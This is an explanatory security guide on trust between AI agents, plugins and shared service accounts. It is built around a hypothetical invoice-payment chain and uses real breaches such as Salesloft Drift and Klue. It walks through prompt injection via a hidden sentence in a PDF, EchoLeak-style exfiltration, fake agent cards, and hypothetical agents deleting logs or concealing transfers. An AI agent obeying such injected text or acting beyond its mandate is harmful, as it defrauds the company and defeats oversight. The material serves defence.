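# Trust between AI agents and insider misuse: securing agents, plugins and service accounts

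## What agents, plugins and service accounts are, and how trust passes between them

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions towards a goal. A chatbot answers questions, while an agent can read a mailbox, look up a record and send money. To do that, it needs plugins, add-ons that let it read data or act, and usually a service account, which is an account for software rather than a person. Many companies now run several agents that hand work to one another, so a payment at the end of the chain may be based on an email that no employee has read.

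An agent's goal can be loose, and the agent works out the steps for itself. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written with the cyber security agencies of the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives the example "minimise downtime for this server".

### One invoice, three agents

A hypothetical company has a mail agent, an invoice agent and a payment agent. Between them they use four plugins, and all four log in to the company's systems with one shared service account. A supplier emails a PDF invoice for €4,800.

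The mail agent first calls the mail plugin, which opens the accounts mailbox with a token belonging to the service account. A token is a digital credential that lets its holder use a service, usually for a limited time and purpose. The common "bearer" type works for anyone who holds it. The mail agent then passes the attachment to the document-parser plugin, which turns the PDF into text. The parser needs only that one file, yet it has the same login as the plugin that sends money. The mail agent is relying only on the word of whoever sent the email.

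Next, the mail agent sends the invoice agent the supplier's name, the amount and the bank details. The invoice agent looks the supplier up through the supplier-database plugin, again under the shared account. The database confirms that the supplier exists, but the invoice agent has only the mail agent's message as a source for the contents of the invoice. It then sends a payment request to the payment agent, which relies on that request when it calls the payments plugin. The payment system receives a valid login from the service account and logs that account's name, which doesn't show which agent or plugin was behind the request.

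So the credential stays the same throughout while the chain of statements grows. By the last step, the payment depends on the sender, parser, mail agent and invoice agent all having passed on true information.

### How MCP and A2A connect the parts

The company's agents reach their plugins through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for this purpose. Its main software kits had close to half a billion downloads a month, according to Model Context Protocol (2026). According to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview*, the application that contains the model (the "host") opens a separate connection to each plugin (a "server") and requests a list of its tools. Each entry has a name, a plain-language description and a specification of the inputs the tool accepts. The host merges these lists into one registry for the model. The model picks a tool and fills in the inputs,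 the host sends the call, and the model reads the result.

A plugin author's text reaches the model twice in that sequence, first in the tool's description and then in its result. The Model Context Protocol specification therefore instructs developers to treat descriptions as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and to get the user's consent before any tool runs. It also states that the protocol cannot enforce either rule. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance warns that agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions.

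Usually, an agent logs in to a plugin, and the plugin logs in to the mailbox or database behind it. For the agent's login, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) follows OAuth, a long-established standard for giving software limited access through tokens. MCP's documentation makes this optional, though it strongly recommends it where a plugin handles personal data or the company needs an audit trail. The plugin's own login is outside the specification, as Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed?* (2026) points out, so a company can comply fully with MCP and still run four plugins on one account.

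Agents hand off work to each other using A2A (Agent2Agent), a protocol Google published in April 2025, whereas they use tools through MCP. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reports that more than 150 organisations support A2A. An agent publishes an agent card, a file at a fixed web address that lists its skills, its network addresses and the login methods it accepts. Another agent fetches the card and sends a message. The receiving agent can then open a task, which moves through defined states such as "working" and "completed", and return the result as an "artifact".

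A2A treats the remote agent as opaque. The caller sees that agent's card and the progress of the task, but not the agent's tools, memory, model or plan. This suits two companies that want to cooperate without opening their systems to each other, but it also means the invoice agent cannot check whether the bank details in the mail agent's message came from the supplier database or from a PDF that arrived this morning.

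Red Hat's *How to enhance Agent2Agent security* (2025) explains that the calling agent obtains its credential outside the protocol and sends it in the header of the web request, separately from the conversation, and that the card must never contain it. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) notes that the card can, however, list the permissions needed for each skill, so the payment agent could require more permissions from a caller who wants a payment than from one who wants a status report.

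### Identity, permission and trust in content

These mechanisms handle authentication, which establishes who is making a request, and authorisation, which determines whether that party may do what it requests. Neither establishes whether the content of a message is true or whether the recipient should obey it.

Suppose the PDF contains a sentence too faint for a person to notice, which says that the supplier has changed banks and that the finance department has confirmed the new details. The parser extracts this sentence with the rest of the text, and the mail agent's model includes "new bank details, confirmed by finance" in its message. The invoice agent confirms that the mail agent's credential is genuine and that the mail agent has permission to submit invoices. The supplier database still holds the old account number, but the invoice agent accepts the message's explanation for the mismatch.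 The payment agent runs the same checks on the invoice agent and pays the thief, without anyone stealing a password or any agent exceeding its permissions.

The trick in the PDF is a prompt injection, which is text that an agent reads as data but then follows as an instruction. It works because a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, with no reliable boundary between them. The attacker does not need to interact with the agent directly. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes a variant of EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant. An outsider sends an email with hidden instructions, and when an employee later asks the assistant to summarise the thread, the assistant sends earlier messages and attachments out of the company. It uses the employee's own permissions, so its actions pass access checks.

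Whether a message is true and whether an agent should obey it are separate questions, so a defence against false information may miss unauthorised instructions, and vice versa. A filter that checks for injected commands would let through a forged invoice that contains a false account number but no hidden instruction. A supplier's email may correctly state that "your payment is overdue", but that does not give the supplier the right to direct the payment agent.

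Stronger logins do not establish whether an agent should be trusted. Agents can sign their cards cryptographically, and in the second part of the same guide, Ghumare says that a team adopting only one security measure should check those signatures. But a valid signature shows only that the card is intact and that the holder of a particular key signed it. Whether to trust that key holder with the work is a separate decision. The card also enters the calling agent's model as text, so it can carry a prompt injection. A2A Project's *a2a-samples* tells developers to treat everything an outside agent sends, including cards, messages, artifacts and task statuses, as untrusted input.

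### Why agents strain existing account systems

Account systems developed around people, who answer for what they do, and fixed programs, whose code an administrator can read to see what access they need. An agent chooses its actions as it runs, so the administrator has to grant access before anyone knows how the agent will use it. This makes it hard to apply least privilege, the rule that an identity should have only the access its current task needs. Because an agent's tasks vary, administrators are tempted to grant enough access for all of them.

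Agents also read text from strangers and, unlike a payroll program, may act on what it says. According to Australian Signals Directorate guidance, some agents create other agents to do parts of a job. Each new agent needs credentials, and the quickest source is the agent that created it. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03*, a security vendor's digest, lists as a common pattern a highly privileged manager agent giving its full access to a worker agent with a narrow task. An agent that works for an employee often uses the employee's login, so the agent's actions appear in the logs as the employee's.

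Tabata (2026) argues in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that the access problems agents raise are not very new. Software has held long-lasting access on users' behalf for years, and OAuth already has ways to renew that access or request more of it midway through a job. Agents make such cases more common because they keep working long after the user has gone and discover new needs as they go. This seems right about logins, and it helps companies that already run a competent identity system. It does not help with the poisoned invoice, because OAuth can verify the mail agent's identity and its permission to submit invoices but cannot check whether finance confirmed anything.

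### Three abuses, and where OWASP puts them

An agent can mislead other agents because an attacker has deceived it, like the mail agent above, or because it was hostile from the start. Sotiropoulos describes an attacker who registers a fake agent under a copy of a real agent's card, so that other agents send the fake one their instructions.

An insider (a person with legitimate access, such as an employee, contractor or administrator) can misuse an agent that has more access than they do. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance describes an agent that installs software updates and has broad rights to change files. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone who lacks its high privileges gets it to use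 them on their behalf.

An attacker who compromises a plugin or account can use its access. The same guidance describes a scenario similar to the invoice company's. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and other agents rely on its output. An attacker takes over a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow, gains the agent's privileges, changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because every action is taken under a trusted identity. At the invoice company, the document parser would be the obvious target, since it looks harmless and shares its login with the payments plugin.

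In December 2025, OWASP, an open community of security specialists best known for its lists of common software weaknesses, published its top ten security risks for agents. According to OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025), the list took more than a year of work, with input from over 100 researchers, practitioners and companies. All ten risks could affect the invoice company.

| OWASP entry | What goes wrong | In the invoice company |
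|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Planted text changes what the agent is working towards | A sentence in the PDF redirects the mail agent |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a permitted tool in a harmful way | The payment agent pays one invoice twice |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | An agent inherits, reuses or leaks access beyond its task | The parser holds a login that can send money |
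| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | An outside plugin, prompt or agent brings in hostile behaviour | An update to the parser contains an attacker's code |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code | The mail agent runs a script from an attachment |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | False stored information steers later decisions | A planted note exempts one supplier from checks |
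| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Agents accept forged, altered, replayed or unexamined messages | The invoice agent acts on a forged message from the "mail agent" |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One error spreads through linked agents | A misread total passes through every step to payment |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | People approve something harmful because the agent sounds sure | A clerk releases a payment that the agent calls verified |
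| ASI10 Rogue Agents | A compromised or drifting agent pursues aims of its own | The payment agent makes transfers and conceals them |

Cases of one agent misleading another belong mainly under ASI07, whose definition covers missing encryption, authentication and "semantic validation", which means checking a message's meaning as well as its origin. Checking meaning matters because authentication can expose the fake agent with the copied card, but not the mail agent, which has a genuine credential and is passing on a falsehood. A compromised plugin falls under ASI04 and an over-powerful shared account under ASI03. Insiders have no entry of their own. The update agent's case fits ASI03 best, because the harm comes from a person acting through the agent's privileges.

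The evidence behind the entries is uneven. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, which announced the list, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario name an incident for six of the ten, including EchoLeak for ASI01 and an exploit of a GitHub plugin for ASI04, but none for ASI03 or ASI07. The procurement agent and the update agent are also hypothetical scenarios, written by the five governments' agencies. The mechanisms are clear enough that defenders should not wait for a famous case, but published incidents provide much more evidence of hijacked agents and bad plugins than of agents deceiving one another.

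## Listing agents and credentials, and finding the weakest path to valuable systems

Securing a system of agents starts with a list of what is in it. At the invoice company, someone would find the parser's route to the payment system only by listing both plugins and noticing that they use the same login. So the list has to cover credentials and connections as well as agents, and someone has to keep comparing it with what is running.

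### Finding agents that nobody reported

Asking each department which agents it runs is a reasonable start, but people report only the agents they remember and are willing to mention. The systems that grant access provide better evidence, because an agent can do little inside a company without an account, a key or an employee's permission.

The best place to start is the identity provider, such as Google Workspace or Microsoft Entra ID, which employees use to log in to other systems. It records OAuth grants, the permissions that employees and administrators have given to outside applications. An administrator can sort these by what they allow and start with the ones that let an application read all mail or all files. The payment system, customer database and cloud platform usually have their own service accounts and keys, which may not appear in the identity provider's records, so someone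 has to export lists of them separately.

Keys also end up in source code, configuration files and support tickets, where secret scanners look for text that has the form of a key. To find plugins, an administrator can collect the MCP configuration files on laptops and servers, which name the MCP servers each host connects to. The administrator can also collect the lists of agents that staff have built on the company's agent platforms. Network logs and expense claims can reveal AI services that employees signed up for privately. None of these methods will detect an employee who pastes customer records into a personal account on a home computer.

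A break-in at Vercel, a company that hosts websites and applications, shows why the OAuth grants should be checked first. Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) describes an office suite, launched in June 2025, in which consumers work with AI agents. At least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. According to Trend Micro (2026), password-stealing malware infected Context.ai in about February 2026, and attackers then used its Google Workspace tokens to get into Vercel's internal systems. They reached environment variables, the settings that applications load when they start, for a reportedly limited number of customer projects. Vercel (2026) later found a small number of additional compromised accounts.

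Context.ai pointed out that Vercel was not its customer (The Hacker News, 2026), so an accurate list of Vercel's suppliers would have left Context.ai out. Forrester's *Not A Vendor, Still A Breach* calls this a "definition gap" rather than a procurement gap, which seems right. A company that counts only the firms it pays as third parties will miss tools that employees can connect with one click.

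### What to write down

Each agent, plugin, service account, key and OAuth grant gets its own record. For the document parser, the record might look like this.

| Field | Entry for the document parser |
|---|---|
| Owner | A named employee in the finance systems team, and a deputy |
| Purpose | Turn invoice attachments into text |
| Access it needs | The one file it is converting |
| Access it holds | Mailbox, supplier database and payments, through the shared service account |
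| Who may instruct it | The mail agent |
| What it reads | PDFs from anyone who knows the accounts department's email address |
| Which agents rely on it | The mail agent directly, and the invoice and payment agents through the mail agent's messages |
| Credential | The shared account's token, with its dates of issue, expiry and last use |
| Supplier and version | The developer, the installed version and the person who approved it |

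The most useful thing in the table is the gap between the access an agent needs and the access it holds. The record of the access it holds has to come from the systems that grant it, because design documents describe only the intended access. The owner should be a person who still works at the company, since a team name often stays in use after the team is gone.

"Who may instruct it" and "what it reads" should be kept separate. Although only the finance department may tell the mail agent what to do, anyone can send it text to read. That difference makes prompt injection possible, so a reviewer can use it to identify the agents that need the closest attention.

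To keep the list accurate, the Australian Signals Directorate guidance recommends maintaining a trusted registry that ties each agent's identity to approved roles, regularly comparing it with the agents that are running, and refusing access to any agent or key not in it. It also recommends a similar registry for third-party components and an allow list of tools and versions. Refusing access gives owners a reason to register their agents, because unlisted ones stop working.

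The rule fails, however, where components share an account, because a registry can't exclude an unknown program that holds a registered credential. If a developer at the invoice company installs a fifth plugin and gives it the shared token, the payment system will let the plugin in.

### Following the links

Once the records are complete, someone can draw the system as a graph in which each record is a point. An arrow runs from A to B if controlling A gives some control over B, for example because A holds B's password, can change B's code, or sends text that B acts on.

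The arrows show the direction of control, which can be opposite to the direction of the calls. For example, the mail agent calls the parser, but the arrow points from the parser to the mail agent because whoever controls the parser decides what the mail agent reads.

The next step is to mark the points worth stealing from or taking over. The obvious ones give access to money, personal data or administrator rights, but the power to create accounts, issue tokens or change the code that other components run also counts as an administrator right. The search then works backwards from each target, listing everything with an arrow leading to it, then everything with an arrow leading to those points, until nothing new appears. If the search reaches something a stranger can interact with, such as a mailbox or a public chat window, there is an attack path, a chain of components and permissions that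 leads from a first compromise to something valuable.

For the invoice company, this takes a few minutes on paper. The shared account and the payments plugin are one arrow from the payment system. The other three plugins are two arrows away because each holds the account's token, and the payment agent is two arrows away because it tells the payments plugin what to do. Behind the payment agent come the invoice agent, then the mail agent, then the parser, which is also one of those three plugins. The parser therefore has a short route to the money through the shared account and a longer one through the agents' messages.

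The procurement scenario in the Australian Signals Directorate guidance follows the same pattern, with a compromised low-risk tool leading to payment rights. The organisation grants the procurement agent broad access "to reduce friction" and evaluates its permissions only once, at deployment, while other agents come to rely on it over time. In graph terms, the agent starts with too many outgoing arrows and then gains more, but nobody updates the graph. A review of the tool alone would have found little to worry about, because the danger lies in the agent's access.

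In a second scenario from the same guidance, a customer support agent uses an outside scheduling component. The company grants the component broad access at start-up, and the system keeps reusing that first decision. An attacker who compromises the component can call sensitive account functions that should need a fresh check each time, then move on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. A graph would show the links between those agents, but it would show the stale permission only if the records include when the system last checked it.

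A large graph will contain far more paths than anyone can close, so the reviewer has to decide which to close first. One method is to estimate the chance that an attacker gets across each arrow and multiply the chances along each path. Software can find the most likely path by using the negative logarithm of each chance as the arrow's length and searching for the shortest path. The estimates are usually guesses, so it often makes more sense to look for arrows that many paths share. At the invoice company, every short route to the money runs through the shared account.

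### What the shared account costs

When plugins share an account, each one has the access of the most privileged plugin, so an attacker will presumably target whichever is easiest to compromise.

Suppose the yearly chance of compromise is 2% each for the mail, supplier-database and payments plugins and 10% for the parser, which handles complicated files from strangers. These numbers are invented, and the sum treats the compromises as independent of one another. With one shared account, an attacker reaches payments if at least one of the four plugins falls. All four stay safe with a probability of 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.90, or 84.7%, so the chance of an attacker reaching payments is

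1 − 0.98³ × 0.90 = 15.3%.

If each plugin has its own account with only the access it needs, the direct path runs through the payments plugin alone, and the chance is 2%. The same calculation shows how much intermediate measures would help.

| Arrangement | Yearly chance of an attacker reaching payments |
|---|---|
| One shared account | 15.3% |
| Shared account, payments plugin made perfectly safe | 13.6% |
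| Shared account, parser made as safe as the others | 7.8% |
| Parser on its own account, other three still sharing | 5.9% |
| Four separate accounts | 2.0% |

Here, moving the parser off the account removes more than nine percentage points of risk, while perfecting the payments plugin removes less than two. Security budgets nevertheless tend to go to the component that handles the money. Giving each component its own identity has drawbacks, such as more credentials to issue and renew, but on these figures moving the parser would be worth considerable extra work.

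The independence assumption has a limited effect on this estimate. Plugins may share a code library or a careless administrator, so one cause could compromise several at once. But however the plugins are connected, the chance that at least one is compromised must be between 10%, the largest single chance, and 16%, the sum of all four.

More importantly, the sum leaves out dishonest employees and theft of the shared token from somewhere other than a plugin, such as a backup or a developer's laptop. It also assumes that separate accounts are really separate. Four accounts with the same broad permissions would be no safer than one shared account. If all four plugins run on one server where each can read the others' files, an attacker who has compromised the parser may be able to take the payments plugin's token.

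The largest omission is that a compromised agent can attack another through the messages it sends. A compromised parser with no access to payments can still change the account number on an invoice, so that the payment agent sends the money to the wrong account. If this worked half the time, another invented figure, the chance of a fraudulent payment would be 1 − 0.98 × 0.95, or 6.9%, even with four separate accounts. A thief can also try this by emailing a forged PDF, without compromising any plugin. The real chance is therefore at least 2%, and bringing it closer to 2% depends on checking whether the information in the messages is true.

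### One chat agent, hundreds of companies

The August 2025 data theft through Salesloft Drift followed the same pattern, but across companies. Drift is an AI chat agent that Salesloft sells to businesses for their websites. Many of these businesses had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they keep their customer records, so Salesloft's systems held OAuth tokens for those businesses.

An attacker had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, the code-hosting service, between March and June 2025. According to the company's statement, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* (2025), the attacker downloaded code, added a guest user, and later entered Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took customers' tokens. The attacker used the tokens to log in to one company's Salesforce after another, exported records in bulk and searched them for further credentials, such as Amazon cloud keys and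 passwords. These thefts ran from 8 August to at least 18 August, according to Google's account of its investigation, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August.

Salesforce accepted the attacker's requests because they carried valid tokens. The attacker did not have to deceive the chat agent, and Larsen and colleagues found no flaw in Salesforce's core platform. Tyler McLellan, a Google analyst, says in CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* that a single token stolen from Salesloft gave access to the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift. CyberScoop noted in a later article that Salesloft had not explained how the attacker got into the GitHub account.

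Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company that used Drift to let website visitors contact it, published a timeline of the attack on its systems. The attacker logged in on 12 August, spent hours on 14 August studying how the support system worked and how many requests it would accept, and returned on 16 August to count the records. On 17 August the attacker used a bulk export to copy the text of the company's support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job. Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from the remaining logs.

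Customers sometimes paste keys and logs into support cases, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text. It replaced them all and saw no suspicious activity connected with them. The attack path therefore ran from Salesloft's code, through Drift's token store and Cloudflare's Salesforce, to the accounts of Cloudflare's customers. A graph built only from permissions would have missed the last step because the keys were in a free-text field. An inventory should therefore include a scan of the data that each plugin can read.

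Reports of how many organisations the theft affected range from a "small number" to 760, partly because they count different things.

| Who counted | Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Google, late August 2025 | Over 700 | Organisations that the theft may have affected |
| Salesforce, late August 2025 | A "small number" | Its own customers, with no figure given |
| Companies themselves, by early September 2025 | 22 | Organisations that had confirmed an impact |
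| ShinyHunters, an extortion group, September 2025 | 760 companies, 1.5 billion records | The group's own claim |

The first two figures come from CyberScoop and the third from The Hacker News (2025). *ShinyHunters claims 1.5 billion Salesforce records stolen in Drift hacks* (Dissent, 2025) reproduces the report by the journalist Lawrence Abrams that made the group's claim public. Extortionists profit from looking successful, but the number of companies this group claimed is close to Google's. The safest summary is that the tokens exposed hundreds of organisations. It is less clear how many lost important data, because the figure of 22 includes only those that had come forward by then.

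### What "82 to 1" counts

Articles about securing agents often open with a ratio of machine identities to human ones, usually 45 to 1 or 82 to 1. In the surveys behind these ratios, "machine identity" means roughly the same as "non-human identity", which is any identity that belongs to software, such as a service account, an API key holder or an agent.

The higher ratio comes from CyberArk's *Machine Identities Outnumber Humans by More Than 80 to 1* (2025), a press release from a company that sells identity security. The market researcher Vanson Bourne surveyed 2,600 cybersecurity decision makers in 20 countries, all at organisations with at least 500 employees. The ratio is therefore based on managers' reports rather than a count of accounts, and the managers may not know the true figure. In the same survey, 47% said they could not secure "shadow AI", the AI tools that staff use without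 approval, and tools that managers can't control are hard to count.

Writers usually credit the 45 to 1 figure to the 2022 edition of CyberArk's survey. Some growth since then is likely, given how much software companies have moved to the cloud. But according to Vanson Bourne's *2025 Identity Security Landscape* (2025), the firm keeps some questions from year to year and adjusts or replaces others, so only selected findings are comparable. Unless the question and the definition stayed the same, no one can say how much of the near doubling in three years is growth.

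The definition alone can change the ratio a lot. A cloud program may create a new identity for a job that lasts two minutes, and a count could include all of these identities, only those that exist at one moment, or none. Certificates and API keys raise the same problem.

A high ratio isn't necessarily a bad sign, either. If the invoice company gives each of its three agents and four plugins its own identity, its count goes from one to seven, but the parser can no longer reach the money. A company needs to know how many of its non-human identities have a current owner, how many hold more access than they use, and how many can reach something valuable. Respondents to CyberArk's survey put the share of machine identities with privileged or sensitive access at 42%, yet 88% said their organisation applied the term "privileged user" only to people. If both figures are even roughly right, many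 companies leave almost half of their machine accounts out of the reviews they reserve for powerful users.

### How inventories fail, and how to notice

Some inventories fail because they omit a component, as with the office suite at Vercel. Others fail because a component stays active after people forget about it. Klue, which sells market intelligence about competitors, had this problem in June 2026. Huntress (2026), a security company that was among the victims, reports that the attackers seem to have got in with a long-unused credential that still worked. Klue had created it to prototype an integration that it later abandoned. According to BetaKit, the credential reportedly dated from a limited pilot in 2022.

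The attackers used it to insert code that collected the tokens linking Klue to its customers' systems. FINRA (2026), the US brokerage regulator, lists nine connected platforms, including Salesforce, Google Drive and Slack, and says more than a dozen organisations confirmed they were affected.

The sources describe the credential slightly differently. FINRA calls it a service-account credential, while Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026) calls it a GitHub personal access token that someone had already compromised. The investigators could not establish how the attacker obtained it. Either way, the credential was no longer needed but still gave access to the service that held everyone's tokens.

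Klue already ran regular audits for exposed secrets as part of its penetration tests. These audits look for keys stored in the wrong place, so they can easily miss a properly stored key that nobody needs any more. The fields for purpose, owner and last use would catch it. A monthly report of credentials unused for 90 days takes little work to produce, and an old credential that suddenly becomes active should trigger an immediate alert. In this case, Salesforce warned Klue on 12 June about suspicious activity from its integration service.

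Even a complete list of suppliers can omit the systems each one is connected to. Salesloft at first indicated that the Drift theft affected only customers who had linked Drift to Salesforce. On 28 August, Larsen and colleagues added that the attacker had also taken tokens for Drift's email integration and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. They advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised. A company that had listed Drift only as "sales chat" would have had to work out during the incident what Drift could reach.

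Elastic (2025), a search software company, knew that it used Drift, so it investigated after the public disclosure even though nobody had notified it of any impact. It found that its Salesforce data was untouched but that one email account, connected through the email integration, had been exposed.

Cloudflare was slower to respond. Salesloft cut the Salesforce connections and published a notice on 20 August, but Cloudflare had no indication that this affected its own systems until Salesforce and Salesloft contacted it on 23 August. The thief had finished by 17 August, so an earlier response could not have prevented the theft of the support cases, but it could have shortened the time during which the 104 stolen tokens still worked. A company can respond earlier by having someone watch the security notices of every supplier in its inventory that holds its tokens.

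A company should test its list before a supplier's disaster. The simplest test is to compare the list with live systems. A running agent that isn't listed may be unapproved, and a listed agent that isn't running may have left behind working credentials that need deleting. Another test is to pick 50 random service account actions from the logs and try to trace each to one agent or plugin and its owner. At the invoice company, every attempt would end at the shared account, so the company would find the problem before an attacker did.

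A method ecologists use to estimate how many animals they haven't seen also works for agents. Suppose a search of OAuth grants finds 60 agents, a search of network logs finds 50, and 40 appear in both (these numbers are invented). The network logs contained 40 of the 60 agents from the first search, or two thirds. If they contain two thirds of all agents, the 50 found there imply a total of about 75. The two searches together found 70, so about five are missing.

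This estimate is reliable only if the searches are independent, and they usually aren't. An employee who is hiding an agent will avoid both the company login and the company network, so the true number of missing agents is probably higher than five. One way to check the estimate is to plant a harmless test agent without telling the team that keeps the inventory, and time how long they take to find it.

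## Giving each agent its own identity and short-lived credentials

The invoice company's inventory showed that it needs to replace its shared service account. Each of its three agents and four plugins needs its own identity, so that the payment system can refuse requests from the document parser and the logs can show which program made a payment. Permanent logins would solve only part of the problem, because a thief could copy one and use it for years. The new credentials should also expire quickly and, where possible, work only for the program that requested them.

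### What goes wrong with shared and permanent logins

*Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the shortcuts companies take to get agents working quickly. It draws on public comments and industry discussions, so it shows which shortcuts exist but not how common each one is.

One shortcut is to give an agent a login that belongs to a person or to other software. Nobody can then tell from the logs who acted, which matters most for payments and health records. Shared logins are also hard to change, so people tend to put it off. If the invoice company suspects that the parser has leaked the password, someone has to update all four plugins at once, and payments stop if they miss one.

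Another shortcut is the static API key, a string that a service accepts from anyone until someone cancels it. Such a key usually gives access to everything the service offers, according to NIST, so the company can't limit one agent to reading and another to writing.

Some employees run an agent on their own computer under their own account, so it can open whatever they can. If a supplier record disappears from the invoice company's database, the login won't show whether the clerk or the clerk's agent deleted it. A dishonest clerk could delete the record and blame the agent. NIST suggests running local agents in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what a program can reach.

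### From registration to retirement

The document parser has an entry in the registry of approved agents and plugins. *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group with contributors from Google, IBM and Intel, recommends recording the software's owner, version and risk level, the identities it may use, and whether it is active, revoked or deprecated. The company should also record a fingerprint of the approved code, a short value that changes if anyone alters the code.

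Next, the company needs to distinguish the real parser from a program impersonating it. A password would have to be stored somewhere, and something else would have to protect it. Attestation avoids this problem by having a trusted component inspect the running software and confirm its identity.

SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying software, is the main example. In SPIRE, the reference software for the standard, a central server first confirms each machine's identity, for instance by checking a document signed by the cloud provider. When the parser starts, it requests an identity from a helper program on its machine, without sending a password. The helper queries the operating system for the calling process, its user account and its software package, then compares the results with the registry.

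This check confirms that approved software is running in an approved place, but not that the agent is behaving well. The mail agent that read the poisoned PDF would pass, because the hidden sentence changed its model's input without changing its code.

An agent's behaviour also depends on its model and its written instructions, so a check of the code alone would miss an insider's edits to the instruction file. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests that companies can require a signed list of the model, its version and its provider, and block high-impact actions if the running model doesn't match. But a company that rents its model can't inspect the provider's servers, so it has to trust the provider's version label.

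Once the parser passes, the server issues it a workload identity, a credential for one piece of running software. A SPIFFE name consists of a trust domain, usually the company, and a path such as "finance/document-parser". *AI-Auth* (2026), a draft internet standard, gives each agent exactly one identifier and says the identifier is insufficient without a cryptographic credential tied to it. In SPIFFE, that credential can be a certificate. The helper generates two matching keys on the parser's machine, puts the public key in the certificate, and gives the private key only to the parser.

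The certificate identifies the parser but doesn't define what it may do. To get permission to act, the parser presents the certificate to an authorisation server, which checks the company's rules and returns a token limited by audience (the service where it works), scope (the actions it allows) and expiry time (when it stops working). At the invoice company, the tokens might look like this (the lifetimes are only illustrations).

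| Plugin | Audience | Scope | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail | Mail server | Read the accounts mailbox | 1 hour |
| Document parser | Attachment store | Read the one file it is converting | 5 minutes |
| Supplier database | Supplier database | Look up records, with no changes | 1 hour |
| Payments | Payment system | Create payments up to a set limit | 5 minutes |

The three agents also get tokens, each valid only at the plugins that agent calls. A token's audience, which specifies where the token is valid, is easy to overlook because everything works without it. If the payment system ignored the audience, an attacker who controlled the supplier database could collect the token that the database plugin presents and try it on the payment system.

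NIST points out that a new token format doesn't narrow access by itself, because an administrator can put the old broad permissions into it. Rich Authorization Requests, an extension to OAuth, lets software request permission for a specific action, so a token could cover a single payment of €4,800 to one supplier. Tokens can also carry the authority of the user an agent works for.

If a system accepts only a password, the company can put a broker, a small program that holds the password, in front of it. The plugin presents its short-lived token to the broker, which checks the request and adds the password. For outside services, workload identity federation can remove the need for a stored key. The service is set up to trust the company's issuer, checks the credential and returns a short-lived token of its own. NHI Mgmt Group's *Workload identity federation sets the baseline for AI agents*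 reports that Anthropic now supports this as an alternative to API keys.

Shortly before its credential expires, the parser requests a new one, and the checks run again. If someone has replaced the parser's code or an administrator has suspended its entry, the renewal fails.

The Coalition for Secure AI says that a company retiring an agent must revoke the agent's identity and tokens, erase its private keys, deal with any sensitive data it holds, and withdraw the rights it has passed to others. Short token lifetimes help if someone overlooks a token, because removing the agent's registry entry stops renewals and the token soon expires. By contrast, the abandoned credential at Klue still worked when attackers found it. The company should keep the agent's logs and not give its name to a new agent, since an investigator might then confuse the two.

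### What NIST asks of tokens and signing keys

NIST and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote their guidance on tokens, known as IR 8587, for federal agencies and their cloud providers. NIST (2026) announced the final version on 15 September. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA and NIST Issue Guidance to Protect Cloud Identity Tokens*, reports its main requirements:

- a token lasts one hour at most
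- every token names its audience
- the issuer rotates its signing keys, the secret keys with which it signs tokens
- signing keys stay in isolated storage
- tokens stay out of logs

Jadhav (2026) adds in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* that signing keys in high-impact systems, where a failure could do severe damage, have a 90-day limit.

The guidance is voluntary, but a policy or contract can make it binding, according to the December 2025 draft of *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025). The invoice company could therefore write the one-hour limit and the audience rule into its contract with a cloud provider.

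IR 8587 covers tokens that an issuer signs with a private key and that services check with the matching public key, according to Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026). The guidance includes tokens for automated services but mostly leaves out other kinds of credential, so a company could follow it closely and still run its agents on static API keys.

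The one-hour limit exists partly because signed tokens are hard to cancel. A service can check the signature without contacting the issuer. This is fast, but the service may not learn that the issuer has cancelled a token. Every service can enforce the expiry time without hearing from the issuer. A one-hour token stolen at a random moment has half an hour left on average.

Shorter token lifetimes mean more work for the issuer. Seven identities that each renew one token every hour need 168 tokens a day, or 2,016 if they renew every five minutes. Software handles that easily, but with five-minute tokens, a ten-minute issuer outage stops payments.

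Even a five-minute token may last long enough for a thief, since the Drift attacker copied Cloudflare's support cases in less time than that. But the attacker had spent days preparing, and would have needed a new token each day if tokens had expired after an hour. Short lifetimes therefore help most against slow, careful thieves, and only if the thief can't get back to where the tokens are stored.

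### Why a stolen token works for anyone, and how to prevent it

A bearer token works for whoever presents it. With proof of possession, the program presenting the token must also prove that it holds a particular private key, which it never sends.

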